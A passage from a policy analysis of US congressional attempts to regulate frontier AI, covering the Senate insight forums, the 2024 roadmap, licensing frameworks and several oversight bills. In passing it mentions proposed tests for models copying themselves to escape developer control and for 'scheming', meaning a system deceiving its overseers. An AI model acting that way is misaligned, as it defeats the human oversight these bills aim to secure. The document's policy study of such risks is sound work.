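| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No figure |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | About 10 besides the hosts |
| 5 and 6 | 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | 18 and 16 | 11 besides the hosts, over both |
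| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 besides the hosts |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk | 17 | 2 besides the hosts |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 besides the hosts |

The two at the eighth forum were Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. Miller's lists for forums five to nine include fifteen senators besides the hosts. Fourteen caucused with the Democrats, and the only Republican was Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who attended the national security forum. Schumer said in May 2024 that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum. More than 65 had come to the first, so the other eight seem to have drawn only a handful of new senators.

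These attendance lists support only limited conclusions. Miller pieced them together for closed meetings, and they count a senator who stopped by briefly the same as one who stayed to the end. They also leave out staff, who do much of the work on a bill. About 60 staff members came to the second forum, and staff made up most of the audience on 1 November because senators had floor votes. The eighth forum drew more guests and staff than usual, and it met on a day when Congress was finishing the annual defense bill and the parties were fighting over spending.

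Attendance is an unreliable measure of concern, because a senator could care a great deal about frontier AI and still think the forums a poor use of time. Neither Richard Blumenthal nor Josh Hawley, the two senators who wanted to license advanced models, is on the list for the eighth forum, and Hawley had refused to attend the first. Still, the party imbalance is hard to explain by busy schedules alone, because Republicans and Democrats had the same floor votes. The imbalance suggests that the group's bipartisanship depended heavily on Rounds and Young.

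### Closed doors, company men and lost time

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, objected before the first forum began. She told the *Washington Examiner* that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, they should do it in public (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). A hearing would have let senators ask hard questions, sometimes of witnesses under oath, but the forum did not. Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023).

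Two other Republicans stayed away for similar reasons. Lindsey Graham compared the forum to lawmakers consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems, according to Communications Daily (2023). Marco Rubio said he was not surprised that big companies favored regulation, because only they could afford to deal with regulators. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, questioned whether the participants adequately represented the public's concerns.

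The organizers defended the forums against these criticisms. Schumer said senators needed experts on such a technical subject, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded American chip production. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Young challenged the critics to say who was missing. Some likely critics did not object, including Bernie Sanders, who saw nothing wrong with a dialogue. Blumenthal defended talking to executives in private as well as in public. He had met Microsoft's president before questioning him at an open hearing, held the day before the forum.

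On balance, the organizers had the stronger argument about access, since the same executives also testified in public and the guest lists became more varied. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, was unhappy with the first list but glad of the later ones. The ninth forum's list was less varied, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests and most of the rest from technology and defense. Warren was right about the drawbacks of secrecy, though. The group's appendix links to written statements from most of the experts at the later forums, but outsiders cannot check which arguments persuaded a senator, and no senator had to take a position on the record.

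One complaint was that the forums gave participants too little time to speak. Sixteen people shared two hours at the fourth forum, or seven and a half minutes each, and Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity and technology, told Miller that she had no chance to return to discrimination in lending. Critics outside the forums thought the series took too long. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the format "not efficient" while committees were already drafting bills, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

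The group replied that the forums would complement the committees, not hold them up. Committees were indeed free to act. Schumer had asked the chairs in June to look for bipartisan ideas, and the Senate had held around a dozen AI hearings by mid-September. But nearly eleven months passed between his speech and the roadmap. By then the 118th Congress had less than eight months left, with a presidential election in that time. A committee chair deciding in the autumn of 2023 whether to push a large AI bill also knew that Schumer, who controlled floor time, had said the experts should come first.

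### What the roadmap asked for

The group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page document titled "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The document is a long series of recommendations, mostly to Senate committees, and contains no bill. Its usual verb is "encourages", because four senators cannot give committees orders.

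The roadmap uses "encourages" for requests of very different strength. The AI Working Group encourages the Appropriations Committee and the executive branch to "continue assessing" how to meet the need for federal investment, "with the goal of reaching as soon as possible" at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI. It also encourages appropriators to "develop emergency appropriations language" to close the gap between current spending and that target, and then lists pages of items to fund.

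The group encourages committees to "develop an analytical framework" setting out when a requirement to evaluate models before deployment would be warranted. A committee that followed this suggestion would still have to decide whether to have a testing rule and then write it. In the meantime, the group "encourages companies to perform detailed testing" and not to release systems that fall short of industry standards.

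The difference arose partly because the senators had a spending figure ready to adopt, three years old and from a respected commission, but no equivalent for testing. Experts at the forums had proposed several ways of deciding which systems to regulate, including the amount of computation used in training, the size of the model and how people used it. The group preferred to focus on what a system can do, which is closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. It suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" where direct tests were inadequate, and a compute threshold would be an obvious candidate. But the group could have recommended a provisional threshold for committees to improve on, as it did with money, where the details were just as open. More likely, the four senators agreed on spending but not on compulsory testing.

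The roadmap recommends that committees study the larger dangers. It recommends that they define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how great the risks would be, and base policy on the answer. It also recommends that they work out whether and when to put export controls on powerful AI systems, and consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data. Classification would be a far more drastic step than a testing rule. The roadmap does not recommend licensing, the best-known proposal of the previous autumn.

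Schumer presented the roadmap to the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He called the funding a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", although the roadmap proposes $32 billion as a yearly level, with emergency money only to make up the shortfall. He hoped Congress would pass legislation by the end of the year, and the Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections that same day. There was not yet an agreement with the House, and Schumer said he planned to meet Speaker Mike Johnson soon to see how to make the effort "not just bipartisan, but also bicameral".

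### What the participants had wanted

Judging by what the experts had requested, technology companies and defense contractors could be satisfied with the roadmap. Technology companies had pressed hardest for research money, and they got a figure and a deadline of sorts. Defense contractors had also asked for more money. Alex Karp, who ran the data company Palantir, told Axios that spending on military AI should rise "dramatically", and the roadmap supports adding defense projects to any emergency funding.

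Civil society groups had mostly asked for enforceable rules. Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted a law requiring tests of AI tools before and after release, modeled on environmental impact assessments. The roadmap suggests "case-by-case requirements" for high-risk uses, if committees find them necessary. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller that safeguards for national security uses of AI had "barely taken shape" and that Congress must act. On autonomous weapons, the roadmap says committees should assess whether to put parts of the Pentagon's existing policy into law. National Nurses United, a union, had asked for legislation making employers prove that AI was safe and giving nurses the right to bargain over it. The roadmap encourages employers and developers to consult workers, and it encourages committees to draft bills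 on retraining. Its firmest commitment to these groups was support for "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", which several guests at the sixth forum had wanted.

The people most worried about advanced AI gained less from the forums, but they still saw some value in them. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask about p(doom). The roadmap supports funding for the AI Safety Institute, for testing models and for assessing whether AI makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build. This work is useful, and a government would need it to impose a testing rule later, but it does not itself make testing mandatory.

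### The bill the four senators wrote themselves

The group's four members did introduce one bill together, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 (S. 3050), in October, at about the time they announced the second forum. According to Miller, it would have set up a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws in software. It also called for reports and analyses on data sharing, the regulation of AI in finance, and military uses.

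S. 3050 is the best evidence of what two Democrats and two Republicans could agree to write into a bill that autumn. It closely resembles the AI provisions Congress was already putting in defense bills, and it placed no new duties on developers of frontier models. The four may have meant it as a modest start while the forums continued, which would fit Rounds's comment about leaving the larger ideas to committees. When the roadmap came out seven months later, the only part of the bill the group singled out for support was Section 3, a review of gaps in financial regulation.

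## The case for mandatory licenses and federal oversight

The AI Working Group's roadmap left out licensing, although other senators had been arguing for it since the spring of 2023. The most prominent, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wanted a federal body with legal power over the companies that built the most capable models. The idea was first discussed in full at their Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 16 May 2023, where its supporters already disagreed on many points.

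### The hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for specific rules in plain English. Altman said he would form an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licenses. He would also require models to pass safety tests before deployment, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and have independent experts check that companies complied.

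Marcus wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. A developer would have to argue that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to 100 million people. An agency would then monitor the product after its release and could recall it.

Montgomery preferred what IBM called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on whether the technology needed its own agency. She said she didn't think so, though some tools might need a license. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that rules based on use would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. But she also could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman told her he meant licenses for future systems approaching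 artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023.

Graham's model was nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license. He thought companies would behave better if an agency could put them out of business. The law firm Pillsbury named Graham and three Democrats, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Kennedy called Marcus's proposed safety review "a good one" but was not sure he agreed with it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked mostly about privacy and musicians' rights.

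Hawley was skeptical, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead creating a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that the law had gaps, such as how to treat misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was itself powerful.

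Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, had a different doubt. He warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Both senators publicly described how a licensing body could fail shortly before they proposed one.

### The framework, clause by clause

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections. The framework, which Blumenthal's office published as a single page with five headings, combined the licensing agency that Graham and Altman had discussed with the lawsuits Hawley wanted.

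The licensing clause would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Many developers in the second group do not work on frontier models.

To hold a license, a company would have had to give the body information about its models and maintain four programs:

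- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of harmful incidents

The body could audit companies seeking licenses, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would cover the body's staff, to guard against the capture Hawley had described. The body would also track AI's economic effects, including on jobs.

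The liability clause would let the body take action against AI companies, and let private citizens sue them, when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would also clarify that AI is not covered by Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. It was unsettled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model writes. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming its protection, and Marcus said nobody really knew whether it applied.

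Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill on that point in June 2023, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230 immunity from claims involving generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Because the bill would only have removed a defense, a person harmed by a chatbot would still have needed another law to sue under, which the framework's private right of action was meant to provide.

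The national security clause called for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions on transferring advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency clause would have required developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. Providers would have had to label deepfakes, and the oversight body would have kept a public database of models and serious incidents.

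The last clause was meant to protect consumers and children. Companies using AI for consequential decisions about people would have had to tell them and let them ask for a human review. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI involving children but did not specify them.

### One developer under the framework

Suppose Congress has copied the framework into law word for word, and a company called Larkspur, with 200 employees, is training a model about as capable as GPT-4 in early 2024. Larkspur plans to sell access through an app and, six months later, to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

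Larkspur has to register, since its model closely resembles the senators' example. If the model were slightly weaker than GPT-4, Larkspur's lawyers could not tell whether it had to register, because no threshold for computing power or test scores defines "sophisticated". A start-up that adapts Larkspur's model for hospitals would have the same problem.

The lawyers also need to know when to apply. The duty falls on companies "developing" models, which suggests that Larkspur should have registered before training began, but the condition about testing before deployment suggests that it only needed to register before release. The oversight body has no deadline for its decision, and it is unclear whether that body would be a new commission or an office in an existing department.

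Larkspur sets up its four programs, and its testers then find that the model gives a novice some useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The company has still met the license conditions as written, because they require a testing program but no particular result. The senators surely wanted the oversight body to be able to refuse a license in such a case, but they did not say what test result would justify a refusal.

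Larkspur would presumably be punished for releasing the model without a license, but the framework specifies no fine and does not expressly authorize the oversight body to halt a release. A person harmed by the model could sue, but it is unclear whether they would have to prove that Larkspur had been careless. If Larkspur published the weights, anyone in China could download them, so a strict export rule might prohibit open release altogether.

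The framework left the threshold, the agency, the penalties and the timing to be settled later, and these details would have decided which companies fought the bill and how hard. A rule that applied to five companies and carried small fines would have drawn different opponents than one that made every facial-recognition start-up wait a year for permission. A senator could endorse the framework in September 2023 without accepting either rule.

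### The argument over licensing

The main argument for a license is that it allows a check before a model causes harm. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a brief from an advocacy group that wanted the framework enacted, held that developers struggle to predict which skills a new model will have. If so, a company can create a dangerous capability without intending to, and somebody has to look for it before the public gets access. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and damages cannot undo a harm such as an epidemic. The group also argued that good safety practices already existed but only government could make every developer adopt them.

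This argument is much stronger for future models than for GPT-4, as Altman had told Hirono. Because the senators named GPT-4, opponents could reply that millions of people were already using such a model without a catastrophe. The senators' supporters could answer that a regulator needs practice on manageable cases before it handles dangerous ones. That would justify registering and testing GPT-4-class models more easily than it would justify letting the regulator keep them off the market.

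Critics feared that large companies would turn the system to their own advantage. Marcus warned the subcommittee of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", while nothing really became safer. Altman, who ran OpenAI, agreed that this was a danger and said the pressure should fall on his company, Google and the few other leaders. A high threshold for licensing would do that. The Center for AI Policy also suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for detecting fraud. Both ideas are reasonable, but the framework had neither, and it covered facial recognition. Its conflict-of-interest rules might have kept regulators honest without making a license cheaper for a small company.

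Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down. Some people had taken his earlier enthusiasm for licensing as evidence that it would suit OpenAI, but if licensing had mainly been a way to shut out competitors, the company would have had good reason to keep asking for it. Altman may, however, simply have adjusted to a new administration. Either way, senators who had counted on the industry's support in 2023 could not rely on it to last.

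Licensing is harder to apply to open models because a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so revoking its license achieves little. Altman wanted the law to leave room for open-source developers and independent researchers, and a licensing threshold would protect most of them. But near the frontier, a regulator that takes misuse seriously may have to forbid open release of some models. That would be a real loss for advocates of open models, which a well-drafted license could reduce but not remove.

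The most damaging objection to the framework was that there was no agreed test of danger. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, supported the general effort but noted that licensing would first require definitions of AI safety, responsibility and harm. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had raised the same problem at the hearing when he asked Altman to define what a law should cover. Altman said a limit based on computing power would be easiest, although one based on capabilities would be more accurate. His examples of capabilities were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. The second is specific enough to test, but the first is so broad that it could cover any persuasive writing.

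Supporters could reply that a law can use computing power to decide which models to examine, and specific tests to decide which of those are safe enough. The Center for AI Policy wanted regulators to adjust the computing thresholds as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of computation. This two-step approach is sensible, and in 2023 it would have been enough for a law requiring registration, testing and disclosure. But to refuse a license, regulators also need a standard for which test results are good enough, and the senators did not yet have one.

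### Why no bill followed

Blumenthal told CTInsider that he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. None appeared that year or the next, and the reasons have to be inferred.

Senate procedure does not explain it, because any senator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission on any day the Senate is in session.

Drafting was probably a large part of the difficulty. Every gap that Larkspur's lawyers found required a decision from the two senators, who had started from different positions. Hawley preferred the courts to an agency, which he expected companies to capture. Blumenthal wanted an agency strong enough to enforce the rules. A one-page framework could include both ideas, but a bill would have had to settle how much power and money the agency got and whether a licensed company could still be sued over a model the agency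 had approved.

The Senate's division of labor also worked against Blumenthal and Hawley. Schumer wanted the forums to come first, and the roadmap then left the drafting to committees. The Future of Life Institute, which favored licensing the most advanced models, warned that this deference could delay legislation until it was too late. When senators introduced bills to oversee frontier models in 2024 and 2025, the Senate referred them to the Commerce Committee. A licensing bill might well have gone there too, rather than to the committee where Blumenthal and Hawley had their subcommittee, and they would have lost control of it.

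These obstacles made a comprehensive bill less likely to pass, which may have made it seem less worth writing, but they did not prevent anyone from writing one. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a short bill on Section 230, and Hawley took it to the floor, so they were willing to press for something on which they fully agreed. The lack of text for a comprehensive bill therefore suggests that the licensing coalition was not deep, at least when judged by its ability to agree on specific wording.

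### A narrower route: four dangers and a number

In April 2024, another group of senators proposed narrower rules, aimed only at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The group consisted of Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office described the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced models. Romney called it "a starting point for discussion".

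The text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) filled several gaps that Blumenthal and Hawley had left. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure taken from Executive Order 14110, if they were general-purpose or meant for one of the dangerous fields. The senators said no such model yet existed, so Larkspur would have been exempt.

Developers would have had to notify the overseer before training, protect the model from theft and obtain a license before release. Licenses would have been tiered, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be restricted to vetted customers. The tiers were the best answer anyone in Congress had given to the objection about open models, though the overseer would still have had to tell low risk from high. The senators had not chosen the overseer. Their options were the Commerce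 Department, the Energy Department, a new agency and a coordinating body modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investments.

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King addressed their framework to the AI Working Group and asked for public comments by 17 May. The group published its roadmap on 15 May, two days before the deadline. In one of the comments, *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the effort but argued that the framework dealt only with misuse, although increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. This was a real omission, but it also made the proposal easier to support, because a senator could vote to keep terrorists from building weapons without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

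The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a full bill on 19 December 2024. In the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, they kept the threshold and chose the Commerce Department for oversight, but dropped the license. A new AI Safety Review Office would have designed an evaluation, which the developer would have run before deployment and reported to the office. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the dangers. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

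Under this bill, a developer could release a model unless the office acted, whereas a license requirement would keep the model off the market until the government approved it. The text did not expressly forbid release during a review, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. The bill set penalties of up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model and fines of up to $1 million a day for other violations.

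The bill also improved the test for danger. The office would have set a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create one of these threats without a frontier model, and the evaluation would have measured how much the model added to that ability. The increase is hard to measure, but it is a much clearer question than whether a model is safe.

Owners of very large data centers would have had to report them to the office. The cutoff was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient, but the office would still have known who could build a covered model. The bill authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside ordinary civil service pay rules, which partly addressed Blumenthal's concern about expertise.

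The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act the first federal bill for robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill was introduced two weeks before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate that day. The American Institute of Physics's bill record, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. The sponsors cannot have expected it to pass. They showed that senators from both parties could write a detailed rule for frontier developers, but they introduced it too late to find out who else would vote for one.

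In the House, the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California had proposed even lighter requirements. Their *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, introduced on 22 December 2023, directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers must publish about their training data and algorithms. The required information included a model's capabilities, limitations and scores on standard tests, according to BillTrack50. The bill would not have blocked the release of any model. Its threshold was far lower than Romney's. BABL AI's *Proposed AI Transparency Act Introduced by U.S. Representatives* describes the bill as targeting models with over a billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. OpenAI had passed that size with GPT-2 in 2019. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) lists five sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after referral to committee.

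| | Licensing framework | Transparency Act | Romney group's framework | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | December 2023 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Trigger | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Over one billion parameters, per BABL AI | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus general or dangerous use | Same, if accessible to US users |
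| Main duty | Register and hold a license | Publish information about the model | Notify before training; license before release | Evaluate the model and notify before release |
| Enforcer | Independent body, unspecified | Federal Trade Commission | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalty | Unspecified; private lawsuits | Commission enforcement | Unspecified | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison |
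| Sponsors | One Democrat, one Republican | Five Democrats | Two Republicans, one Democrat, one independent | Two Republicans, two Democrats, one independent |
| Last action | No bill followed | Referred to House committee | Became the December 2024 bill | Referred to Senate committee |

These proposals had no sponsors in common, except for the Romney group's framework and its bill. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley sponsored the Romney bill, and neither Senate group's text had a House version. Each proposal had a few committed sponsors, but the wider group of worried members had no single bill to join.

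The transparency bill fared better in later years. Beyer reintroduced it on 26 March 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican (U.S. Congress, 2026). By then companies had a reason to want it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that the industry was asking for one federal disclosure rule in place of several state ones.

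### The Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on frontier models on 29 September 2025, two years after their framework. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and gave the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A company that did not comply could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The Romney bill had set that amount as the maximum.

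The bill keeps the framework's central idea that a developer must deal with a federal body before release. It doesn't require a license, but the Energy Department must consider licensing when it recommends a permanent system to Congress. The bill also drops the private lawsuits, the Section 230 clause, the export limits, the public database and the protections for children, and facial recognition no longer triggers oversight. In 2023 Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency to control AI companies and preferred lawsuits, but this bill includes only the agency.

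The senators also addressed dangers that the Romney group had avoided. The program would test for loss of control and for "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. The department would have to draw up options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. But the bill gives the department no express power to block a model because of its test results. If Larkspur built a larger model, joined the program and supplied everything the department asked for, it could release the model even after an alarming result, whereas the Romney bill would have let the government stop the release.

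Both supporters and critics saw the bill as a step toward stronger oversight. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "a serious attempt" at accountability. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provided no new money and argued that its compulsory disclosures and fines amounted to regulation in practice, and that this regulation was certain to grow. The bill would limit that growth by ending the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and by barring the department from changing the threshold without a vote of Congress.

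The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, who blocked the Section 230 bill, has chaired the committee since January 2025. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

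## The case for voluntary standards: the attempt to write the AI Safety Institute into law

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) failed, as licensing had, even though it would have put none of licensing's heavy duties, or any others, on AI companies. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 18 April 2024 with Todd Young, one of the two Republicans in the AI Working Group. It was mainly meant to write the AI Safety Institute into law. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and a later president could close it. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal Executive Order 14110. As MeriTalk reported, the institute's future was in doubt unless Congress acted.

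By December nine senators had sponsored the bill: four Democrats, four Republicans and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent from Arizona. It failed despite support from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so industry opposition, the usual explanation when a technology bill fails, does not account for the outcome.

### What the bill would have set up

The committee's final text, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have given NIST 90 days to establish the institute. Its mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Staff would have assessed systems using public information or information that companies chose to provide. They would also have supported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and developed ways to detect and label AI-generated content. One clause ruled out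 any new enforcement power.

The bill also provided for test facilities, giving NIST and the Energy Department a year to start a joint program that would use the national laboratories and, if necessary, classified sites. The program's priorities included autonomous cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Companies selling foundation models could have voluntarily submitted them for testing.

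Larkspur, the invented company whose model gave a novice some help with a pathogen, could have sent that model to the program and learned how serious the problem was. It could also have released the model without telling anyone. If it took part, it could have marked its material confidential, and only Larkspur and NIST could have seen it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) recommended an exception so that the AI Safety Institute could pass security information to the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

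Much of the rest of the bill promoted AI. It allowed for prize competitions on problems such as detecting fentanyl at the border, called for a list of 20 public datasets to create or improve, and ordered a study of regulations that impede innovation. These provisions helped keep the sponsors united behind the bill. When it passed committee, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, praised the role it gave to laboratories like Oak Ridge, which is in her state, and its study of regulatory barriers. She did not mention the institute in her statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

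Cantwell and Young had already narrowed the bill by then. Under the April version, the institute would have worked with others to regularly evaluate what models can do. It would also have written guidelines for tracking harmful incidents and protecting privacy. The substitute they brought to the committee in July dropped those guidelines and replaced the regular evaluations with a looser instruction to assess systems and support red-teaming.

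The bill provided no money for the institute, which was running on $10 million that Congress had given it in March 2024, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House's AI task force, said of the effort to make the institute permanent, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." That is too harsh, because a president cannot abolish by order a body that a statute requires, but the bill would still have left the institute small.

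### Why OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported it

On 29 July, two days before the committee voted, more than 45 organizations wrote to its leaders in support of the bill. A copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside groups worried about catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories argued that without such an institute, the United States risked "ceding leadership" on AI metrics and standards to other countries, including allies. They also expected safety work to build the trust customers need to adopt AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company had "consistently supported the mission of the institute", IT Brief New Zealand reported.

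The companies probably had other reasons to support the bill. A federal institute could give them one respected set of tests to show customers and foreign governments, and they would keep the right to refuse any test they disliked. Supporting the bill was also an easy way to appear responsible while Congress debated licensing.

In remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said that large AI companies exaggerated the dangers, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded rules that protected them from competition. This theory fits licensing better than it fits S. 4178, since a start-up could have ignored a voluntary standard without penalty. It also does not easily explain who supported the bill. When ITI and ARI (2024), a technology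 trade association and an advocacy group, organized another letter that October, the signatories included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support open models and would be among the first to suffer from rules written to favor incumbents.

### The markup of 31 July

The bill took more than three months to get a committee vote. The committee pulled it and the CREATE AI Act from a scheduled markup in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). On 11 July Cantwell said she wanted to mark up some AI bills at the end of the month, but she would not name them (Axios, 2024). Cruz made scheduling harder by filing dozens of amendments, which an industry source told Axios could take up hours that other senators did not want to waste. Axios attributed the delays to both policy and scheduling conflicts.

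When the Senate Commerce Committee finally met on 31 July, it approved S. 4178 by voice vote, according to its official record (2024). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" and the clerk records no names, so approval does not mean that everyone agreed. Cruz plainly did not, but the use of a voice vote suggests that the opponents saw little to gain from a count.

The CREATE AI Act did get a recorded vote, and the committee approved it 19–7. The bill would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program to give researchers and students access to computing power and data. Democrats and their allies held fourteen seats on the committee, so at least five Republicans voted for it. Cost may explain the seven votes against. The House version authorized nearly $2.6 billion over six years, whereas S. 4178 would have cost very little.

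Cruz lost on his largest amendments. One would have replaced all of S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations drawn from Executive Order 14110, the White House's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights" or any similar document. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. Axios later reported that no other senator supported it. The committee also voted down an amendment to rescind the executive order, although Cruz reminded his colleagues that the new Republican platform called for doing so (FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*).

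But the committee adopted two other Cruz amendments, which became sections 304 and 305 of the bill. Section 304 would have given the President seven days to forbid federal agencies to promote any of thirteen ideas. Some came from older disputes about race, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist, and others concerned AI. Agencies could not have recommended that developers design AI to prevent "disparate impacts" (worse results for one protected group, even if unintended) or that they check for them before deployment. Agencies also could not have called for reviews of developers' data for what the government considered bias or misinformation.

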